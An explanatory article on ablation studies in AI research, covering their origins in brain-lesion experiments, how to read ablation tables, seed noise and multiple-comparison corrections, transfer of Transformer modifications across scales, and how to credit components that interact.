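# What ablation studies show about why an AI model was designed and trained as it was

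## What is an ablation study, and what can it be asked to show?

In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace one part of an AI system and measure how its performance changes. The part may be a layer of a neural network, a portion of the training data or a setting of the training process. Papers that introduce a new model often include a table of these experiments, which readers treat as evidence that the model's design is good.

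When removing a part lowers a model's score, people often also conclude that the part would help in other models, that it works the way the paper describes, and that the designers included it for that reason. An ablation can provide evidence about each of these claims, but it supports some far better than others.

### How a model gets its design

Developers settle most of a neural network's design before training starts. They choose an architecture, which specifies the kinds of layer the network has, how many there are, and how they connect. They choose a data recipe, which specifies the text or images to train on, how to filter them, and in what proportions to mix them. They also set the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights, the numbers that training does learn. Every run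 also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same design with different seeds produce slightly different models.

To compare designs, developers need a metric, a number that scores the result. A common one for language models is validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text kept out of its training data, so a lower loss is better. Developers also use task scores, such as the share of exam questions the model answers correctly.

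Developers can seldom predict from theory which choice will give the best score. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, wrote that most learning algorithms are "too complex for formal analysis" and that experiment was the natural alternative. He also pointed to learning methods that looked sensible but made performance worse. Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *AutoAblation*, described a similar problem a generation later. They compared deep learning systems to brains because researchers lack good models of how either works, and wrote that developing a strong model involves making many design decisions and trying many configurations. So a developer who wants to know whether a stricter data filter helps usually has to train one model with it and one without.

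### From brain lesions to speech recognition

The method comes from surgery. Since the early 19th century, physiologists have removed parts of animals' brains to see what the animals could no longer do. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens published a famous case in 1824, which W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* reprints. He cut away the cerebellum of a young dog, slice by slice. The dog staggered in zigzags, fell back when it tried to advance and went left when it tried to go right, but in Flourens's judgement it kept all its senses and its intellect. Because only one of the several faculties he observed had failed, he could link the cerebellum to the coordination of movement rather than to the dog's general health. The experiment did not show how the cerebellum coordinates movement.

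Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, extended the term to engineered systems in a tutorial on speech understanding at a 1974 symposium, whose papers appeared in *Speech Recognition* (Reddy, 1975). Speech programs of those years, such as Hearsay-I at Carnegie Mellon University, combined separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which exchanged data through a shared database. Engineers had built every module deliberately, but according to Newell's argument, as retold in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), nobody could tell from the design how much each one contributed, and removing one was a practical way to find out.

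Newell added the condition that the system must degrade gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, though less well, when a part is missing. If a speech program recognises nothing once its sound module is removed, the experimenter learns only that the program needs a sound module, which was already known.

Paul Cohen and Adele Howe took up this problem in 1988, in an article on how evaluation should guide AI research. Many AI programs of the day stopped working when a component was removed. For such programs, Cohen and Howe proposed replacing the component with a simpler one, such as exhaustive search in place of a sophisticated search strategy, and measuring how much performance changed. They also thought a drop in performance was uninteresting on its own, because anyone can predict that a program will do worse without, for example, its cache (a store of results it has already computed).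 Much as Flourens had with his dog, they wanted to know whether performance dropped equally on every type of problem, and if not, why.

In the same year, Langley called the technique "lesions" and credited it to neuroscience. As a practical rule, he held that developers can safely omit a component that does not aid learning.

### What researchers remove, and when

In Sheikholeslami and colleagues' formal definition of an ablation study, the experimenter excludes a set of the model's components in each trial, then trains and scores the model made of the rest. With a network of two convolution layers, a pooling layer and a dense layer, the experimenter might exclude the first convolution layer and the pooling layer in one trial and train what is left. The definition also covers data. With a dataset for predicting house prices, the experimenter might drop the column for floor area and train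 on the number of rooms and the age of the house.

A leave-one-out ablation removes one component from the full system and keeps the rest. Sheikholeslami and colleagues think this may be the most common form. An add-one-in ablation starts from a simpler baseline and adds one component to it. A substitution ablation swaps a component for an alternative.

Removing part of a model without substituting something else is harder than it looks. If a layer is taken out of the middle of a network, the output of the layer before it may not fit the input of the layer after it, in which case the experimenter has to add something to connect them. A hyperparameter such as the learning rate cannot be removed at all, because every training run has one. Ablating it means trying another value, and the result depends on which value the experimenter picks. Hütten and colleagues find that deep-learning papers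 use the word "ablation" for hyperparameter tuning as well as for omitting or replacing components.

The result of an ablation depends on when the part is removed. An experimenter can leave the part out and train the reduced model from scratch, so the remaining parts may learn to make up for the loss. Or the experimenter can disable the part in a finished model, usually by setting its weights to zero, with no further training.

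Ablations done before and after training can give very different results, as they did for DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder then proposes the boxes. When DETR's designers removed the whole encoder and trained the rest, mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell by 3.9 percentage points. Hütten and colleagues instead took the trained model and set to zero a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's self-attention, the operation through which different regions of the image exchange information. Their measure of how well the boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points, from about 70.

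The two experiments use different metrics and remove different amounts of the encoder, so their results don't show that the encoder matters ten times as much in one as in the other. The ranking of the parts is better evidence. Hütten and colleagues had predicted from the designers' results that the decoder's attention would be the most sensitive part of DETR and the encoder's attention the least, but the encoder's attention turned out to be the most sensitive. A likely explanation is that a model trained with an encoder comes to depend on it, while a model trained without one learns other ways to do part of the encoder's work.

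Only an ablation that retrains the model directly tests a training choice. A developer deciding whether to include an encoder is choosing between two training runs, so the relevant evidence is a comparison of those runs. Disabling weights instead shows what one finished model relies on. Disabling the decoder's self-attention in a trained DETR model did almost no harm, but DETR might still have trained less well without it. Disabling weights also can't test a data recipe or a learning rate, because neither is a separate part of the finished model that can be switched off.

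Ablation studies are expensive because every trial requires a training run. Sheikholeslami and colleagues say this expense and the nuisance of maintaining many near-identical copies of the code are the main reasons some researchers skip ablations and credit the whole gain to their own change.

### Reading a results table

For a component *c* of a full system *S*, scored on a metric *M*, the leave-one-out effect is

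effect of *c* = *M*(*S*) − *M*(*S* without *c*)

A positive effect means that the component helps when the score is accuracy, but that it hurts when the score is validation loss, since lower loss is better. In an add-one-in ablation on a baseline *B*, the effect is *M*(*B* with *c*) − *M*(*B*). In a substitution, the second term is the score with the replacement in place, so the effect measures the advantage of *c* over that particular replacement, and a poor replacement makes *c* look better.

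Suppose a team trains a small language model with four features it wants to test. A filter drops low-quality web pages from the training data. Gated layers multiply one signal by another to control how much passes through. Dropout switches off random units during training to discourage memorising. Warm-up starts the learning rate low and raises it gradually. The figures below are invented, and each row is a single training run.

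| Run | Validation loss | Exam accuracy | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.80 | 46.0% | – |
| Filter removed | 2.77 | 43.0% | +3.0 points |
| Gated layers replaced by plain ones | 2.86 | 44.5% | +1.5 points |
| Dropout removed | 2.80 | 46.2% | −0.2 points |
| Warm-up removed | training failed | – | – |
| Filter removed and gated layers replaced | 2.83 | 43.0% | +3.0 points (both together) |

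The full system is the reference for every other row. Removing the filter lowers accuracy from 46.0% to 43.0%, so the filter's effect is +3.0 points. But removing it also lowers the loss from 2.80 to 2.77, so by that metric the filter does harm. Both results can be true if the validation text comes from the unfiltered web, because a model trained only on filtered pages will predict that text slightly less well, even if it does better on exams. A team that picks its metric after seeing this row can argue for either conclusion. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, therefore advises researchers to fix one primary metric before the experiment and to report the secondary ones whether or not they favor the method.

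The row for the gated layers is a substitution, with a result of +1.5 points. Gated layers often contain more weights than plain ones, so unless the team matched the model sizes, some of the 1.5 points may come from the larger model rather than the gating. A difference between two runs that could affect the result, other than the component under test, is called a confounder.

Dropout has an effect of −0.2 points, so under Langley's rule the team should omit it. But a gap this small could easily come from the random seed, and with only one run per row, the team can't tell whether it did.

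The warm-up row has no number because Newell's condition fails. The team knows that this model needs warm-up at this learning rate, but not how much warm-up helps or whether the model could have trained without it at a lower learning rate. Substituting a shorter warm-up might have been more informative than removing it.

A reader can use the last row to calculate the filter's add-one-in effect. A model with plain layers scores 43.0% without the filter and 44.5% with it, a gain of 1.5 points, which is half the effect calculated from the leave-one-out row. Both calculations are correct, because the filter improves the score more when the model has gated layers. Researchers call this an interaction.

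### Four claims

When a paper offers an ablation in support of a component, it may be offering it for any of these claims:

1. The component helps in this system.
2. It helps in other systems and at other scales.
3. It helps by a stated mechanism, the process inside training or the trained model that the paper describes.
4. The designers chose it for that reason.

The invented filter shows that each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose the 3.0-point difference holds up when the team repeats its runs with new seeds, so the filter helps in this system. Another team could still gain nothing from adding it to a model trained on textbooks and encyclopedias, which have few bad pages to remove.

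Limits like this are common, and a good report includes them. Krishnamachari works through a simulation that replaces one rule for scheduling computer jobs with another, which is in effect a substitution study. The rule that always runs the job with the least work remaining cut the average completion time by 63% under light load and by 92% under heavy load, and the advantage shrank when job sizes varied less. Readers told only that the rule saves 60% would not know under what conditions that holds.

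Suppose next that the filter does help, in every model and at every size anyone tries. The team writes in its paper that the filter works by removing false statements from the training data. But the filter also drops short pages, and another group gets the same gain by filtering on length alone, which leaves the false statements in. The team's explanation is wrong, although all the numbers in its original table are still correct.

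Even if the explanation is right and removing false statements does produce the gain, the team may have installed the filter for another reason, such as to cut the data down to what its budget could process, or because its previous model had one. It may have run the ablation months later, for the paper. In that case the result could not have been the reason for the choice, even if the measurement is sound. Hütten and colleagues observe that researchers often conduct ablations to justify design choices in retrospect.

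The designers' reason for a decision can also be wrong about the model. They may add a filter because they believe it will remove falsehoods and improve the model, even though it does neither. Their belief still explains why they added it.

The last of these claims can be made about an AI model, which has designers, but not about the dog's cerebellum that Flourens studied. The evidence of what the designers were thinking is mostly outside the model, in what they wrote down and when they ran each experiment.

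## Is the measured difference real, and does it recur in other models?

In the invented ablation table, the model scored 0.2 points higher without dropout, and the team could not tell whether dropout was harmful or the seed was lucky. To find out, the team needs to know how much the score varies when only the seed changes. An effect much larger than that variation is probably real for this model. Testing whether the effect recurs in other models requires more experiments, in which other people build the component into those models.

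### The noise floor

Researchers call the spread between runs that differ only in their seed the noise floor. To estimate it, they train the same design several times and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. For *n* runs with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mean *x̄*, this is

*s* = √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1) )

They can then express any effect as a multiple of it:

*z* = (score with the change − mean score of the baseline) / *s*

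In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters three times, using different random seeds, and averaged its accuracy over twelve standard tests. The runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of about 0.208 percentage points. A modified model's *z* is the number of standard deviations between its score and that mean. A score of 48.50% would give a *z* of 1, which a change of seed alone could easily produce, while 49.22% would give a *z* of about 4.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a change with no effect gives a *z* between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, so many researchers start to take an effect seriously at 2.

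With the same noise floor, the invented team's dropout result would have a *z* of about −1 and its filter result a *z* of about 14.

The amount of noise depends on the metric. Zhao and colleagues also trained their baseline on a different make of chip, with the same code, settings and data order. The twelve-test average barely changed, from 48.20% to 48.21%, because gains on some tests offset losses on others. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 58.7% to 61.7%, while accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 56.2% to 54.1%. A two-point gain would be almost ten standard deviations on the average but could be noise on WinoGrande alone.

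### The best of twenty useless changes

Suppose a team tries twenty changes, none of which has any effect, and trains one model with each. Each *z* is then a random draw with an average of zero, but the largest of the twenty averages about 1.9. With a standard deviation of 0.21 points, the best of these useless changes will typically seem to add 0.4 points, and there is a 37% chance that at least one has a *z* above 2. If the team publishes only the best result, readers won't know that it tried nineteen other changes. The problem grows with the number of trials. If an AI agent tries 500 useless changes and keeps the best, that change will have a *z* of about 3 on average.

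The Bonferroni correction addresses this with a stricter threshold. Researchers usually state the threshold as a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from the baseline as the one measured if the change has no effect. A common threshold is 0.05, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2 in either direction. At that threshold, twenty changes with no effect produce one false positive on average. The correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for twenty, so a change needs a *z* of about 3 to pass. The typical best-of-twenty result, at 1.9, falls short, and the chance that any of the twenty passes is at most 5% if none has an effect. Multiplying each p-value by twenty and keeping the threshold at 0.05 is equivalent.

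The Bonferroni correction also rejects many changes that work. A change that truly adds two standard deviations would pass in only about 15% of single runs. Krishnamachari therefore recommends a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, when researchers run many tests to report which ones succeeded. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported successes, rather than the chance of getting any.

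Either method works only if the team counts everything it tried, including metrics it looked at and dropped. A simpler safeguard is to retrain the winning version with new seeds. The team picked it partly because its first run was lucky, and that luck does not carry over.

### Forty modifications in one codebase

The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. In the three years after its introduction in 2017, researchers proposed many modifications to it, but few were widely adopted. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They rebuilt more than 40 of the modifications in one codebase and compared each with a baseline model of 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, with few exceptions, and matched most designs to the baseline in either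 parameter count or computation.

Each design was run five times for the first eighth of training to measure how much the loss varied between runs. The baseline's average loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Replacing its activation function, the nonlinear function inside each layer, with GeLU gave 2.179, less than one standard deviation from the baseline. Replacing it with SwiGLU, a gated version, gave 2.127, which is 11 standard deviations better.

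Most of the modifications brought no meaningful gain, although the papers that proposed them had generally reported one. Those that did help were mostly small changes such as SwiGLU, designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly, and designs first developed in this same codebase. That last group suggests that a gain can depend on unreported details of the code.

Mistakes in reimplementing the techniques could also explain the missing gains. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Most of the techniques were not checked by their inventors, but these replies make widespread error less likely.

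SwiGLU's gain did last. It is part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues used five years later.

### The same question at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a larger model. Their paper's count of 20 methods includes the baseline. They picked the modifications by hand to cover the main parts of a Transformer, so the results do not give a success rate for published modifications in general.

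Every model trained on the same 23 billion tokens (pieces of words) in the same order, with the same learning rate and other training settings. Only the part under study changed, and the computation per training step stayed within 0.13% of the baseline's. Each run took about 16 hours on eight accelerator chips. The main measure was the average across the twelve tests.

Many of the modifications concern attention, the operation by which a Transformer gives each earlier word a weight and combines information from those words in proportion to the weights. A function called softmax normally makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to one.

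Of the 19 modifications, six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven were within that range. The table lists the six improvements and the worst failure. The corrected p-value is the ordinary p-value multiplied by 19, and the last column gives the result of a later check at 3 billion parameters.

| Modification | What it changes | Accuracy at 1.2B (points) | *z* | Corrected p | Accuracy at 3B (points) |
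|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.47 | 0.00015 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | moves the steps that rescale the network's signals | +0.67 | +3.19 | 0.027 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +2.51 | 0.23 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | rescales signals both before and after each sublayer | +0.51 | +2.45 | 0.27 | +0.99 |
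| ReLU² | uses a simpler activation function, without a gate | +0.49 | +2.36 | 0.35 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | lets some attention units mask words for others | +0.45 | +2.15 | 0.61 | +1.07 |
| Sigmoid Attention | weights each word independently of the others | −16.12 | −77.68 | below 0.0000001 | −18.03 |

Softpick and HybridNorm are the only improvements that remain statistically significant after the correction, and five of the six failures also remain significant. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU² also count as improvements.

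### What three seeds reveal about the spread

These p-values treat the standard deviation as exactly 0.21 points, although that estimate comes from only three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.11 to 1.3 points. At the upper end, Softpick's gain would be less than one standard deviation. Krishnamachari advises at least ten runs, which would narrow the interval to 0.14–0.38 points if the estimate stayed at 0.21.

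Student's t-test allows for this uncertainty and for the error in the baseline's mean. With three baseline runs and a single run of the new method, a result would have to lie about 22 standard deviations from the baseline to remain significant after correction for 19 tests. Only the three largest failures are that far away. Zhao and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed scores, but there were only three scores, and it can never produce a value outside their range. They acknowledge that intervals calculated this way are too narrow.

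It is also unclear what their seeds changed. According to the main text, they changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, but according to an appendix, the data order stayed fixed. If the order stayed fixed, the noise floor leaves out one source of variation and is probably too low.

Softpick has better support than its *z* alone provides, because Zhao and colleagues trained it with two more seeds. Its three runs scored 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, all above the best baseline run of 48.53%. A t-test comparing the two sets of three runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. They think the number of methods tested does not weaken this evidence. But they chose Softpick for extra runs because it was among the strongest methods, so the p-value needs some correction. Multiplying it by 19 gives 0.10.

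QK-Norm also had three runs. Pooling the spread within all three sets of runs gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, which is more trustworthy than a figure from one set. With this figure, Softpick's result from three runs still holds after the correction, but HybridNorm's result from a single run does not.

Small effects take far more training runs to detect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, Krishnamachari gives the approximate number of paired runs as 8/(Δ/*s*)², where Δ is the smallest effect of interest and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. With a noise floor like the one above, *s* is about 0.3. To test for an effect of 0.2 points, like the invented dropout result, the team would need 18 pairs, or 36 training runs, for one row of its table.

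### The check at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues next trained 13 of their configurations, including the baseline, at 3 billion parameters with the same recipe. Ten finished and three broke down, including HybridNorm, one of the two earlier survivors. The researchers tried HybridNorm with three seeds, and every run produced invalid numbers between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000.

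Three failures so close together are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to the way HybridNorm rescales signals after they pass through part of a layer, which can destabilise deep networks. The larger model had 28 layers, and the smaller one had 24.

But Zhao and colleagues may not have tested quite the design proposed in *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In that design, attention also rescales three internal signals, its queries, keys and values, and Zhuo and colleagues credit this step with keeping training stable. Zhao and colleagues don't mention the step when they describe their own version. Zhuo and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the full design on a trillion tokens and reported stable training, though the model had only 16 layers. So the failure at 3 billion parameters is evidence against the simplified version under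 this training recipe, but the published design might not have failed.

All seven of the promising modifications that finished at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by between 0.93 and 1.69 points. Two of them had been within the noise at 1.2 billion, including the one with the largest gain, a combination of QK-Norm and a gated activation function called GeGLU. The seven results are not independent, because they are all compared with the same single baseline run. If that run was unlucky, every gain is too large by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues tested only methods that had either a positive result or a clear failure at the smaller size, so the results at 3 billion don't show how a change with no effect would score against this baseline.

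The order also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth of the seven. Each was run only once, so the differences between them are too uncertain to rank them. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the direction of each effect carried over.

I would read the paper's title with some caution for the same reason.

QK-Norm beat the baseline over three seeds at 1.2 billion parameters (uncorrected p = 0.015), but the difference was not significant after Bonferroni correction. It beat the baseline again at 3 billion. A modification can have a real effect and still fail the correction because there is too little evidence for it.

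### When loss and accuracy disagree

All these conclusions are based on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also recorded validation loss for six of the models at 1.2 billion parameters, and those results suggest different conclusions.

| Model | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
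| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid Attention's loss is only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy is 16 points lower. SSMax rescales the scores that go into softmax, and AttnRes changes how layers pass information to later layers. Their accuracy is almost the same, although AttnRes has a much higher loss.

The choice of metric could change a developer's decision. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) reports a speed-up of about 8% when running a complete model with sigmoid attention. A developer who looked only at loss might accept a 2.4% increase in exchange for that speed, but one who also saw the 16-point fall in accuracy would not.

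The verdict on Softpick also depends on the metric. Its loss is 0.008 lower than the baseline's, but the two baseline models trained on different chips differed by 0.015. Softpick is the clearest winner in the study, yet its improvement would be hard to tell from noise if judged by loss.

Narang and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch in 2021. A modification called transparent attention matched their baseline's loss early in training and finished with a loss only 2% higher, but it scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with the baseline's 71.7. Although loss is a poor guide for certain modifications, it is useful on the whole. Across all their designs, loss and SuperGLUE scores ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

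It is less clear why Sigmoid Attention fails so badly. Zhao and colleagues point to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. They report losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other eleven tests. All twelve losses together would lower the average by at most 11 points, so they cannot explain the full 16-point drop.

Part of the reason may be that the version they tested divided every attention weight by the length of the text, 1,024 tokens, so no token could receive a weight above 1/1,024. Ramapuram and colleagues instead shifted the scores before applying the sigmoid function, so the weights started small but could grow to nearly one. They found that sigmoid attention with this shift and other stabilising measures performed as well as softmax.

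### One recipe for every method

This set-up may put new methods at a disadvantage, because developers have spent years finding good settings for models like the baseline, and a new method may need a different learning rate or starting value. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor that starts at 0.0001. It lost 0.9 points in the test at 1.2 billion parameters, but its inventors had reported gains with settings tuned to suit that factor.

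Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that using one recipe for every method disadvantages any method whose inventors recommend a different one. They argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the confounder they set out to remove, because a gain could then come from the tuning. They accept that their claims are narrower as a result.

Narang and colleagues had gone further, arguing that a useful modification should work without special settings. They also tried tuning one modification that had failed, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations improved on its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. This is some evidence that tuning does not make every failed modification work, but it covers only one of more than 40 methods.

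The reply from Zhao and colleagues is sound for a developer who wants to add a component to an existing recipe without changing anything else. It does not help someone who is willing to retune, because changing the learning rate can reverse which of two designs performs better. A fairer test for that person would give every method, including the baseline, the same tuning budget. Trying five learning rates for each of the 20 configurations would take 100 runs, even with only one seed per setting.

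It is hard to say whether the softpick result has recurred, because two groups tested different formulas. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) gives a word zero weight when its raw attention score is zero or below. Zhao and colleagues applied softmax first and then removed every weight below the average. Zuhri and colleagues found that their version roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters. At 1.8 billion, with the same hyperparameters as softmax, it did worse on all four accuracy tests, by 2.5 to 5.9 points. The gains at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters therefore support Zhao and colleagues' formula, but the best evidence on the published one at a similar size is unfavorable.

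## Which component deserves the credit when components interact?

Zhao and colleagues changed one part of their baseline at a time, so each result shows a part's effect when the rest of that baseline is in place. When parts interact, as the filter and the gated layers did in the invented ablation table, a part's effect depends on which other parts are present, and a team writing a paper can choose which effect to report.

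### Two components, four scores

Two components, A and B, make four possible systems. Write *y*(AB) for the score with both, *y*(A) and *y*(B) for the scores with one, and *y*(neither) for the baseline. The interaction of A and B is

interaction = *y*(AB) − *y*(A) − *y*(B) + *y*(neither)

If the interaction is zero, the pair gains the sum of what each component gains alone. The pair gains more than that sum if the interaction is positive and less if it is negative. Here are two invented cases in which the pair gains 12 points.

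| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Add-one-in effect of each | Leave-one-out effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 60 | 70 | 70 | 72 | −8 | 10 | 2 |
| Dependent | 60 | 60 | 60 | 72 | +12 | 0 | 12 |

In the overlapping case, A and B might be two data filters that delete mostly the same bad pages. Either filter alone adds 10 points, but the second adds only 2 more because few bad pages are left to delete, so the two together add 12. The leave-one-out effects of 2 points each add up to 4, a third of the real gain, while the add-one-in effects of 10 points each add up to 20.

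In the dependent case, A might be a search tool and B a library of documents for it to search. Removing either one loses all 12 points, so the leave-one-out effects add up to 24, twice the total gain. Adding only one to the baseline does nothing, so a team that tests its ideas one at a time would discard both.

For any pair, the leave-one-out effect minus the add-one-in effect equals the interaction. The leave-one-out effect of A is *y*(AB) − *y*(B), and its add-one-in effect is *y*(A) − *y*(neither). Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula above. A table with only one kind of ablation therefore leaves the interaction unknown.

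Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. Each of the four scores has its own seed noise, so with one run per score, the standard deviation of the interaction is twice the noise floor. Zhao and colleagues' baseline has a noise floor of about 0.21 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. The interaction between the filter and the gated layers is 1.5 points, or about 3.6 standard deviations, but distinguishing an interaction of half a point from noise would take many more runs.

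The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose two changes each remove a quarter of a model's errors. Either one alone raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and together they raise it to 77.5%. Adding the two gains would predict 80%, so the interaction is −2.5 points, even though each change removes the same share of the errors with or without the other. When researchers state gains as multiples, they usually predict the joint effect by multiplying. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7 times.

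### Dividing the gain

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain. If the components are added to the baseline one by one, in every possible order, a component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins.

In the overlapping case, A adds 10 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 6. In the dependent case, it adds nothing if it comes first and 12 points if it comes second, which also averages 6. B gets 6 points in both cases too, so the credits add up to the 12 points gained. For *k* components the general formula is

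credit of A = Σ [ |*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*! ] × ( *y*(*S* with A) − *y*(*S*) )

where *S* runs over every set of the other components, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of components in it. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the components of *S* come before A.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions meant to make the division fair. The credits must add up to the total gain. Two components that add the same amount to every combination must get the same credit, and a component that never changes the score must get none. Finally, if a score is the sum of two other scores, each component's credit must be the sum of its credits under those two scores.

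A team that wants to simplify its model needs to know how far the score falls when each component is removed, and components with equal credit can differ widely on this. Removing one of the overlapping filters lowers the score by 2 points, while removing the search tool lowers it by 12, although each has a credit of 6. If the two filters were exact copies, so that the model scored 60 with neither and 72 with one or both, each would still have a credit of 6, but removing one would not lower the score.

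The leave-one-out effect is the right measure for deciding whether to remove a single component. The team then has to measure again, because dropping one of the overlapping filters raises the other's effect from 2 points to 10. Effects can also change while a design is still being developed, as the measured effect of a feedforward layer did during one AI agent's search.

### Testing every combination

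A full factorial design tests every combination of the components. Experimenters can use the results to calculate any interaction and any Shapley value. They usually start with each component's main effect, which is the average score of the runs that include it minus the average score of the runs that don't.

Every run is used to estimate every main effect, so the estimates are precise. Four components make 16 combinations, eight with a given component and eight without it. With one run of each combination, the standard deviation of a main effect is half the noise floor, compared with 1.4 times the noise floor for a leave-one-out effect from two single runs.

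With two components, the main effect equals the Shapley value. With three or more, these measures can differ, because the main effect gives equal weight to every combination of the other components, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of adding the components. Main effects also may not add up to the total gain.

The drawback is that each extra component doubles the number of runs, so *k* components need 2^*k* runs, even with one seed per combination. Ten components need 1,024. At 16 hours each, as for Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, those runs would take an eight-chip machine almost two years. A leave-one-out study of the same components needs 11 runs, or about a week.

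Even very large ablation studies test a tiny part of the possible combinations. *ABLATOR* (Fostiropoulos and Itti, 2023) evaluated 2,337 versions of a Transformer for tabular data to study 21 choices about its architecture, settings and data preparation. If each choice had only two options, there would be about 2.1 million combinations, before counting the study's 11 datasets.

### Eight combinations out of sixteen

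A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations. Experimenters choose them so that they can still calculate the main effects, but they can no longer tell some interactions apart.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used such a design on an AI coding agent. The agent's job was to write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates rock and fluids underground. Ho and colleagues left the agent's language model unchanged and gave it up to four aids:

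- **Retrieval (R)** is a search tool for the simulator's documentation and examples.
- The **stop hook (S)** checks the files when the agent tries to finish, and sends it back to work if they are invalid.
- The **validator (X)** is the same check as a tool that the agent can use while it works.
- **Memory (M)** is a short cheat sheet that is always in the agent's prompt.

Four aids make 16 possible combinations. Ho and colleagues tested eight of these, running each three times on 17 validation tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the agent's files match a reference solution.

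| Combination | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No aids | 0.910 |
| R + M | 0.885 |
| S + M | 0.919 |
| R + S | 0.857 |
| X + M | 0.921 |
| R + X | 0.893 |
| S + X | 0.917 |
| R + S + X + M | 0.885 |

The main effect of retrieval is −0.037, so the search tool made the results worse on these tasks. The validator's effect is +0.011, memory's is +0.008 and the stop hook's is −0.008. Pooling the spreads between runs gives a standard error of about 0.009 for each effect, so only retrieval's is clearly different from zero.

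All eight combinations have an even number of aids, so they include no add-one-in or leave-one-out results, which would need combinations with one or three aids. Ho and colleagues later ran S + X + M, which scored 0.911. The full set scored 0.885, so the leave-one-out effect for retrieval is −0.026.

The design also cannot separate the interaction of R and S from that of X and M, because every run has an even number of aids on. Whenever R and S are both on or both off, X and M are also both on or both off. Calculating either interaction from the table, averaged over the settings of the other two aids, therefore adds and subtracts the same eight scores in the same way and gives −0.0205. This number estimates the sum of the two interactions, and no analysis of these eight scores can separate them.

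Likewise, the interaction between retrieval and the validator cannot be separated from the one between the stop hook and memory, and the interaction between retrieval and memory cannot be separated from the one between the stop hook and the validator. The stop hook and the validator are the pair most likely to overlap, since both run the same check. All three sums of paired interactions are small enough here to be noise, but a sum near zero could also result from two large interactions of opposite sign. Main effects in this design are not mixed with two-way interactions, but each is mixed with the three-way interaction of the other aids.

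### Credit for the stop hook

The aids helped more on ten harder tasks that Ho and colleagues had held back. Without aids, the agent scored only 0.720 on these tasks, mainly because it sometimes produced an unusable file and got zero. It scored 0.768 with X + M and 0.781 with S + X. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.081 without aids to 0.005 with X + M and 0.002 with S + X.

Ho and colleagues say the stop hook helped most on GEOS. Their results barely support this, because X + M has no stop hook and still brought most of the improvement. The validator is in both combinations, but they tested only three of the eight on the harder tasks, which is too few to calculate the main effect of the validator or any other component.

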